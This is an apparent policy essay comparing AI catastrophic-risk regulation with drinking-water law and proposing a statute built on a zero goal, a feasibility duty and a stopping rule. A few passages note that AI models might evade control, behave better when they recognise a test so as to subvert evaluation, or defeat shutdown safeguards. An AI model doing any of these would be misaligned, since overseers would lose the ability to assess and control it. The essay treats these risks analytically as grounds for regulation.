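| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An "acceptable" remaining risk | Reduce risk as far as technically feasible | Usually the provider, under national regulators | Regulators must order further measures |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | None stated | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The provider, under the European Commission | The Commission can order mitigation or a recall |
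| EU code of practice | Risk within the company's own criteria | Don't proceed if the risk is unacceptable | The company, under the Commission | The Commission keeps its powers under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | None | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer | No further duty |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | None | Much the same as California's | The developer | No further duty |
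| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | No superintelligence | Don't build it | Nobody | The ban doesn't reach systems outside its definitions |
| Anthropic's policy | Recommendations for the whole industry | The company's own voluntary commitments | Anthropic | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's policy | Rigorous safety cases, as an aspiration | Don't deploy until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI decides |
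| Amodei's outline | "Very small" risks | Assessment, testing, outside evaluators, speed limits | Government and licensed testers | Government can block the model |
| Burnham's call | Humans always keep control | None yet | Nobody yet | No mechanism yet |

Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems have two legally binding tiers, and neither is set at zero. The California and New York laws impose a duty without setting a goal, Burnham sets only a goal, and the Sanders and Casar bill makes meeting the goal the duty. The EU code, the two state laws and the company policies leave it mainly to the developer to decide how much risk is tolerable.

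### Two tests in European law

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to eliminate or reduce its risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The risk that remains must also be "judged to be acceptable". The first test doesn't mention cost, so as written it is stricter than the feasibility test in American water law.

The second test has no equivalent in a water supplier's duties. A supplier can lawfully deliver water with 9 ppb of arsenic, even though the goal is zero. A European AI provider that has done everything feasible still can't sell its system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Article 82 also requires national regulators to act against a system that complies with the AI Act but still endangers people.

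The Act doesn't define acceptable risk, though, and most providers assess their own compliance. Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes dangers that nobody knows how to reduce, and many people would describe losing control of a very capable AI system as one of these. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later.

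The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate that risk but doesn't specify how far they must reduce it.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. A company that signs it must write down its criteria for acceptable risk, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead with a model only if it meets the criteria. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

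The safety margin resembles the one in a drinking water health goal. But EPA measures its margin from a dose it has found to be safe, while a signatory chooses both its criteria and the margin. Two companies with equally dangerous models could both follow the code even if one releases its model and the other holds back. The Commission can narrow that difference by demanding better mitigation from any provider, restricting a model or having it recalled. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

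### California, New York and the missing probability

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

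A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model.

The definition gives the size of a catastrophe without saying how likely it must be. Suppose a developer estimates that its model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The attack is far above the 50-death threshold, but the expected toll is:

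1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

SB 53 doesn't settle whether that risk is "material" or how much lower it should be. EPA, by contrast, aims to keep the lifetime cancer risk from a carcinogen in tap water below 1 in 10,000. No AI instrument in the table gives a comparable figure.

New York nearly enacted a stricter law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have found a developer liable for releasing such a model even if the developer had followed its own plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the bill's text with duties modelled on California's. New York will still require faster incident reports than California, within 72 hours.

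Disclosure can change behaviour, as Bennear and Olmstead found with water utilities in Massachusetts. But those utilities already had to meet enforceable limits, while an AI developer in California has only the limits it wrote for itself.

That gives developers a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU code, according to Aesop Academy (2026). TensorFeed calls it the part of OpenAI's safety policy "that the law can actually hold it to", while the company's older Preparedness Framework goes further. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

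A company that faces a fine for breaking any published promise will sensibly keep its experiments and ambitions in a separate document, so doing this isn't necessarily evasive. But it means SB 53 enforces the more cautious set of promises, and a developer can revise even those if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### A ban without a feasibility test

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department, according to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Congress has not passed it.

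The bill doesn't need a feasibility test in the way a water law does, because a company can always comply with a ban by not building the system, whereas no treatment plant can remove the last trace of benzene. The difficulty is in defining the precursor traits. If the list is too broad, the bill bans models that millions of people already use, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. If it is too narrow, the ban would neither stop developers from building very dangerous systems that lack the listed traits nor make those systems safer.

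### Anthropic's commitments and its recommendations

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, listed the safeguards that models at each level of capability would need to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. This duty had a real consequence, though Anthropic defined all its terms.

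Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one chapter contains recommendations for industry-wide safety, and the others cover the company's own safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The roadmap consists of public goals on which Anthropic will grade its progress, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

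Anthropic's current policy looks a little like the Safe Drinking Water Act's pairing of a health goal with a limit, because it contains both an ambitious standard and a more modest commitment. Readers can see the gap between the two, which they could not have done if Anthropic had quietly relaxed its 2023 policy. But EPA must set its limit as close to the goal as feasible, and a court can check whether it did. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", so no outside body can make it close the gap.

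The case for the change is that one company's pause doesn't protect the public if its competitors carry on. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei makes a related point in his November essay, which is that one unsafe company can endanger everyone even if most operate safely. This is a good argument for a law that binds every company, but a weaker one for dropping a promise while no such law exists, because a developer's own model can cause a catastrophe whatever its competitors do.

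### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also meet that standard during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

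In September 2026 OpenAI used the Critical threshold for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI decided that the model needed stronger safeguards before release and chose those safeguards itself.

Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because Astra was close to the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's willingness to accept that overhead shows that the policy affects how it operates. But the same company wrote the threshold, tested the model, judged the safeguards and was redrafting the policy, all within about a month. EPA also combines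 several of these roles, but it doesn't sell water, and anyone it harms can sue.

The measures have since become more specific. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, frontier training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. An inspector could check most of these measures, as a water regulator checks a filter, without measuring the chance of a catastrophe.

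OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. This goal concerns the quality of the evidence, so a very thorough safety case could still show that the risk is high.

### Amodei's outline and its critics

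Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them "very small" with the right choices. He also considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

His outline has five parts, which Stanton summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test each model, and the government could block one that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".
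3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A new and much stronger model would have to wait before it could help to build its successors. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Unlike either state law, the second part would stop developers from deciding for themselves how much risk is tolerable. But the outline doesn't define "unacceptable", just as the EU Act doesn't define "acceptable", and the outline doesn't require the best safeguards available. A developer whose model posed an acceptable risk could apparently do nothing more, even if a cheap measure would reduce the risk further.

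Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the fourth part. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was more precise about when the government could block models, and it drew more anger. Politico obtained the draft in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' objection that technology firms would be dictating "acceptable body counts".

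The criticism is partly unfair, because California already uses almost the same numbers, and a threshold for government action doesn't imply that smaller disasters are acceptable. Other laws would still apply to them. But the critics are right that the threshold matters more in a bill about blocking models than in one about publishing plans. A regulator convinced that a model was about to kill 40 people could not have used the draft's power to block it.

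The November outline has done little better. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates. Anthropic can afford testing and evaluators more easily than a new competitor could, but a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to propose letting the government block its models.

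Other federal proposals are further along in Congress, but fewer of their details are public. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions, which would let judges decide what is practicable. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including those of California and New York. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

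### Human control as an absolute goal

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The word "always" makes this principle as absolute as a goal of zero. He wants the G20 countries to adopt the principle in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

Burnham proposed four guardrails to go with it: AI that does what people want and that they can correct, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI used for good. None of them includes a limit, a deadline or a penalty. The prime minister called them the start of a conversation, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence,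 which suggests that even the guardrail on openness may be hard to apply.

The evidence Burnham relied on also suggests that the goal is distant. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had written to him the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

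The institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could turn Burnham's principle into duties, but those for more capable systems would have to rely on safeguards that nobody has yet shown to work.

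## A zero goal for catastrophic AI risk with a duty to use the best available safeguards

No published proposal for AI law appears to combine the two parts of the drinking water design: a nonbinding goal of zero catastrophic risk and a binding duty to come as close to it as is feasible. The statute described below is therefore new, built from parts of the Safe Drinking Water Act. The record of drinking water regulation suggests that it would require more of developers than laws that only make them follow their own plans. But it would let them go ahead with a very dangerous model if they had taken every feasible precaution.

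### Earlier borrowings from environmental law

The closest proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards for the few developers that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. The regulator would consider the industry's best practice but could demand more: "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it." No revision of the standards could reduce the public's safety margin. However, the blueprint has no goal of zero, and it is modeled on financial regulation, such as the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of large banks.

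Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for useful case studies. They scored each agency on five measures, including its fines against large companies and how often its rules mention risk assessment or uncertainty. EPA came first, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. Experts they interviewed added that many EPA rules, such as those on pollutants that may cause cancer, deal with highly uncertain or infrequent risks. Counting words in regulations is crude, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer the results as suggestions for further study, without endorsing any agency's approach.

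Other writers have borrowed different parts of environmental policy. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* draws on a Vermont law that makes large greenhouse gas emitters pay towards the damage. Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supports a bill on strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) by comparing AI development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. In June 2026 Amodei preferred to model AI law on the agencies that regulate aircraft, cars and drugs. None of the three uses the drinking water law's method of setting standards.

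### The statute, part by part

The legislature would name the hazards. ARI lists five, and Anthropic (2026) lists four in its June framework for legislation. Both lists and the EU code of practice include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a statute could start with those three and let the regulator add others. The water record is strong evidence for naming hazards in the statute rather than leaving the choice to an agency, since EPA has regulated far more contaminants on direct orders from Congress than through its own selection process.

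The goal would be that no AI system ever causes or enables a catastrophe. California's thresholds for casualties and damage could define "catastrophe". The text would have to label zero a policy choice, so that a court wouldn't strike it down as one did EPA's zero goal for chloroform. EPA's experience suggests that the goal would make the first standards stricter and then lose most of its influence.

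Each developer would then have to use the most protective set of safeguards that the regulator finds feasible, during training and internal use as well as after release. EPA's definition of feasible mostly carries over, but it doesn't settle whether delay can make a safeguard infeasible, and delay may be the main burden of an AI safeguard. For example, a developer required to spend three more months on testing that would probably catch a dangerous fault will object that its competitors would overtake it. The statute should therefore provide that losing ground to a competitor bound by the same duty doesn't make a safeguard infeasible. That wouldn't answer the objection that foreign competitors aren't bound by the duty, which would probably become the industry's main argument.

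Since nobody can measure the risk directly, most of the duty would consist of required procedures, like the treatment techniques for lead and microbes. A developer might have to train its models without internet access, test them for listed capabilities before each release and stop a job when monitoring fails. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses how specific the requirements for nine AI safety practices should be in legislation, in regulations and in voluntary standards. Experience with drinking water rules supports detailed requirements where trials have linked a procedure to its result, as they have for filters.

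Tests are also likely to be less reliable where developers can influence them. Utilities ran the tap before sampling for lead, and an AI developer could similarly look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. ARI would have government examiners do the evaluations from the start, which is safer if the government can hire enough of them.

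The equivalent of EPA's large-system benchmark would be a reference developer, an imaginary well-funded company that uses the best demonstrated safeguard for each hazard. Judging by the drinking water record, this benchmark would produce stricter standards than one based on the average company. Smaller firms would get no variance, so any that couldn't afford the safeguards couldn't train models of this kind.

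The regulator would not be allowed to weaken a requirement because its costs outweigh its benefits. Congress already rules out such an override for *Cryptosporidium*, and cost-benefit analysis couldn't settle even the arsenic limit. Without an override, the regulator could require an affordable safeguard that achieves nothing, so it should first have to find that a measure reduces the risk from a listed hazard.

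The ban on weakening would apply from the day the regulator issued a standard, and it would also cover deadlines and the hazard list. The PFAS dispute shows why each of these details matters, and it suggests that a government that disliked a standard would look for a legal defect in how its predecessor adopted it. ARI's blueprint has a similar ban, but the blueprint would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, so its permanent minimum standards could all lapse at once.

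### The case for the design

If a legislature adopted zero as the goal and wrote the rest of the law about safeguards, no official would have to name an acceptable number of deaths, and the law could avoid the "body counts" complaint made about Anthropic's draft bill. The advantage is partly cosmetic, because any set of safeguards leaves some risk, just as a limit of 4 ppt for PFOA leaves some expected cancers. But the regulator would at least have to admit that the remaining risk falls short of the goal, whereas a company that meets its own definition of acceptable risk can say it has done enough.

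Supporters could also argue that the duty would tighten as safeguards improve. A fixed list of measures in a statute goes out of date, but regulators could update a duty to use the best available safeguards without a new act of the legislature. The drinking water limit for benzene has not fallen in nearly forty years despite better laboratory methods, so a duty of this kind tightens only if someone is required to revise the standards.

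The strongest advantage is that regulators could enforce the duty without waiting for a risk estimate. An inspector could see that a developer had connected a training run to the internet, and the breach would be as clear as Flint's failure to use corrosion control. Lawsuits offer much weaker protection. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it. The Future of Life Institute adds that victims can't see the design and training choices made inside a company's laboratory. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay them.

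### What the duty would leave behind

Suppose a developer's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the best feasible safeguards reduce this to 0.2%. These figures are invented. If the yearly risk stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is:

without safeguards: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

with safeguards: 1 − 0.998¹⁰ = 2.0%

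The developer has cut the yearly risk by four-fifths and fully complied with the law. The public still faces a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe over the decade. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected death toll is about 20,000.

With five such developers, each independently at 0.2% a year, the calculation covers 50 developer-years:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5%

That is almost as high as the risk from one developer with no safeguards. EPA accounts for a similar problem by allotting only part of a chemical's safe dose to drinking water. A duty applied to each company separately cannot make this kind of allowance.

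In practice, the yearly risk would change over time. If it halved every two years as safeguards improved, one developer's ten-year risk would be about 0.8%. If it doubled every two years because models' capabilities grew faster than safeguards improved, the ten-year risk would be about 12%. A developer could comply fully in both cases, because the duty depends on what is feasible, not on whether the public is becoming safer.

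### Where water is a poor guide

A city has to keep supplying water because people need it for washing and firefighting even when they can't drink it, so it makes sense for the law to require the cleanest water that treatment can produce. Releasing an AI model is optional, but a feasibility duty would only regulate how a company does it and would never require the company to stop.

Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* argues that choosing risk regulation already means choosing to develop and use AI over more precautionary approaches. Negligence law has the same gap, since *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that courts don't currently treat not building a system as a reasonable precaution. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers do, so how to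 build AI matters as well as whether to build it. That is true and a good reason to regulate safeguards, but it doesn't help when no known way of building a particular system is safe enough.

Environmental law has rules for stopping dangerous activities, but they are mostly outside the provisions on health goals and limits. The Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA issue emergency orders when a contaminant poses an imminent and substantial danger and state and local authorities have not acted. In December 2024, EPA issued a ban on making and using TCE, a solvent used to degrease metal, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, with phase-out periods and some exemptions. An AI developer is more like the company that makes a solvent than the town that has to filter it out, so by this comparison the drinking water law is the wrong model to use alone.

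The harms also differ in timing and in how much regulators can learn from them. If a million people each face a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of cancer from their water, about 100 of them will get it over some 70 years. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people also means 100 expected deaths. But the cancers occur gradually, so regulators can study them and tighten the limit. The accident will probably never happen, in which case regulators learn very little, and if it does happen, they can't correct the mistake.

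Governments have often waited for disasters before regulating. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the European think tank CFG, notes that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams only in 1978, after several major failures. That approach fails for an irreversible catastrophe, because regulation would come too late. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Martin Weitzman's argument, made about climate change, that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong policy if it is bad enough.

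An article in Lawfare describes a more formal version, the maximin strategy, which picks the policy with the best worst-case outcome. This works well when only one option could end in catastrophe. It gives less guidance if holding back AI might also lead to millions of deaths, for instance by delaying a defence against a pandemic. Still, the argument supports checking a model before anyone uses it, whereas water regulators can usually correct a standard later without risking catastrophe.

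Another difference is that an AI model may behave better than usual if it recognises a test, whereas testing a water sample doesn't change how much benzene it contains. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that in mature safety fields the system under assessment can't actively subvert the assessment. The regulator can partly allow for misleading test results by relying most on safeguards that don't need the model's cooperation, such as restricted access and an external shutdown system, though a sufficiently capable model could still defeat them.

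### Leading firms and the meaning of "available"

The companies that would have to use AI safeguards know the most about them, so they could persuade the regulator that the best available safeguards are the ones they already use. Amodei's November plan was criticized as regulatory capture, and this statute would be too.

Even a standard based on current practice would improve safety at some companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But OpenAI led on risk assessment, so a regulator that required the best current measure in each area could require new measures from the leading companies too.

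Getting the leading companies to develop better safeguards is harder. A company that demonstrates a costly new safeguard may be legally bound to use it, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. But the same duty would bind its competitors, so a rich company might promote a safeguard mainly because the others couldn't afford it. The regulator would need its own researchers to recognise either tactic.

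The legislature could also reduce the companies' influence through the wording of the duty. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *EPA's Long History of Forward-Looking Standards* contrasts parts of the Clean Air Act that base standards on today's best-performing plants with section 111, which it reads as directed at future technology. A forward-looking duty would let the regulator set a standard that no developer yet meets, with a deadline for meeting it. Legislators could instead name a benchmark themselves, as Congress did with granular activated carbon. That would suit well-understood measures such as secure storage of model files, but it would be premature for methods of making models reliably follow human intentions, because nobody has a comparable benchmark for them.

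### Reviews that keep up

EPA's six-year review cycle would be too slow for AI. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular review and updating as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing.

Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, including the risk that remains after safeguards. ARI would require companies to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to file again within four business days of discovering a major change. This timing is sensible, but reports alone don't change a standard, as EPA's reviews have shown.

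The hazardous waste law that Congress passed in 1984 may be a better model. If EPA failed to set treatment standards for a waste by a fixed date, the law automatically banned putting that waste in landfills. Companies that needed landfills had a strong reason to want the standards finished, and EPA largely met the deadlines. An AI statute could require a yearly review of each safeguard standard and suspend approval of more capable models whenever the regulator was late. The industry would object, with some justification, that it was being penalized for the government's delay, and the legislature would have to fund the regulator well enough to make delays rare.

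### Numeric limits, British upper bounds and bans

Other designs would treat the developer in the example, with its remaining risk of 0.2% a year, quite differently. The ceiling of 1 in 5,000 comes from British industrial safety policy.

| Design | Could the developer go ahead? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero goal with a feasibility duty | Yes, if it uses every feasible safeguard | Never stops a model |
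| Numeric ceiling of 1 in 5,000 a year | No | Relies on an uncertain estimate, and asks for nothing more below the ceiling |
| The same ceiling with a practicability duty | No | Relies on the same estimate |
| Ban above a capability threshold | Only if its models are below the threshold | Asks for nothing below the threshold |
| Zero goal, feasibility duty and stopping rule | No, if evaluators detect the remaining risk or can't rule it out | May block safe models for lack of evidence |

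A numeric tolerance sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Its supporters argue that it makes companies act on their risk estimates and stops them from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. It also leaves companies free to choose better safeguards as they appear. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds should include a safety margin for uncertain estimates.

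Without such a number, companies' own policies can be vague about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on how it set its risk tolerance, partly because words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" let the company decide how much risk was tolerable. The reviewers wanted a maximum risk for each hazard, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity.

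But a company that has to keep its estimated risk below a tolerance has a reason to produce low estimates, and outsiders can rarely prove them wrong. The regulator could avoid this problem by using the tolerance to write the rules rather than to judge each model. It would decide which test results indicate a dangerous capability, then work out how well the safeguards must perform to keep the risk below the tolerance. A developer would only have to pass the tests. The regulator would still have to estimate the risk, but it would do so once, in public, instead of accepting a new estimate from each company.

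Britain combines a limit on risk with a duty to reduce risk further. Its Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public. Below that limit, a company must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Since 1949, British courts have interpreted this to mean that the company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. When the risk is under 1 in a million a year, the regulator normally asks for no further reduction.

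*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists "as low as reasonably practicable" among the established ways of deciding how much risk to accept, and finds that AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. This British duty resembles the American feasibility test but gives cost a larger role. Unlike the drinking water limits, it also has an upper bound on risk, and a company above that bound must stop however much it has spent on safety.

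For industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people at once, the Health and Safety Executive has proposed an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. The developer in the example is ten times above it. The figure was meant for a single industrial site, though, and it would be far too generous for larger disasters. It allows an expected toll of:

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year

To keep the same expected toll for a catastrophe that kills a million people, the ceiling would have to be:

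0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

No existing test could show that an AI model's risk is that low. An upper bound for AI would therefore have to be looser than British policy implies, or it would block nearly every model that could conceivably cause such a disaster.

A ban avoids these estimates and is the simplest answer to a system that nobody knows how to make safe, but it sacrifices the system's benefits. An international ban would need intrusive inspection, which could expose secrets or help authoritarian governments. A ban on its own, like the bill from Sanders and Casar, doesn't make the systems that remain legal safer. A law could sensibly ban the most dangerous systems and apply the feasibility duty to the others.

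### Adding a stopping rule

American air pollution law already combines a technology standard with a later check on the remaining risk. Since 1990 EPA has set limits on hazardous air pollutants according to what the best-performing plants achieve. Within eight years of setting a limit, it must examine the remaining risk and tighten the limit if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. An AI law could use the same two steps, but the check would have to come before each major stage of training or release.

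The hybrid would keep the zero goal, the feasibility duty and the required procedures. It would also forbid a developer to continue with a model in any of these cases:

1. The model has a listed dangerous capability, and the required safeguards are missing or have failed a test.
2. An independent evaluator finds that the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds a published ceiling, which covers all developers together.
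3. The evaluator can't tell whether the risk exceeds the ceiling, because the evidence is too weak.

Existing proposals contain parts of this. One option that Anthropic sets out would let an agency block further models if a developer's own assessment or an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite active safeguards. The agency could do so whether or not better safeguards were feasible. ARI's proposal would halt development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute, which comes close to the third condition.

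Giving one agency this much power is risky because it could favour a company with political connections or block models for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's options for preventing this include making the agency go to court for each remedy and stopping it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The court requirement seems a reasonable tradeoff, but stopping the agency from using its own assessment would leave it unable to act if every evaluator made the same mistake.

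Emergencies need a faster procedure. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That is a fair test for an emergency order, but the ordinary stopping rule should not depend on it, because a model can be too dangerous to release long before anyone can show that harm is imminent.

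The third condition would have the largest effect, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that no known method can ensure that a model acts as intended, so a strict reading of the rule would stop work on the most capable systems until someone found better evidence. It would also delay medical and scientific uses of models that might have proved harmless.

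Legislators who found that too costly could accept weaker evidence or raise the level of capability at which the rule applies, but either would mean accepting a greater chance of catastrophe. The ceiling would also revive the argument about acceptable deaths that the zero goal was meant to avoid. To limit the damage if the ceiling is set too high at first, the ban on weakening should also cover it, so that a later government could lower it but not raise it.
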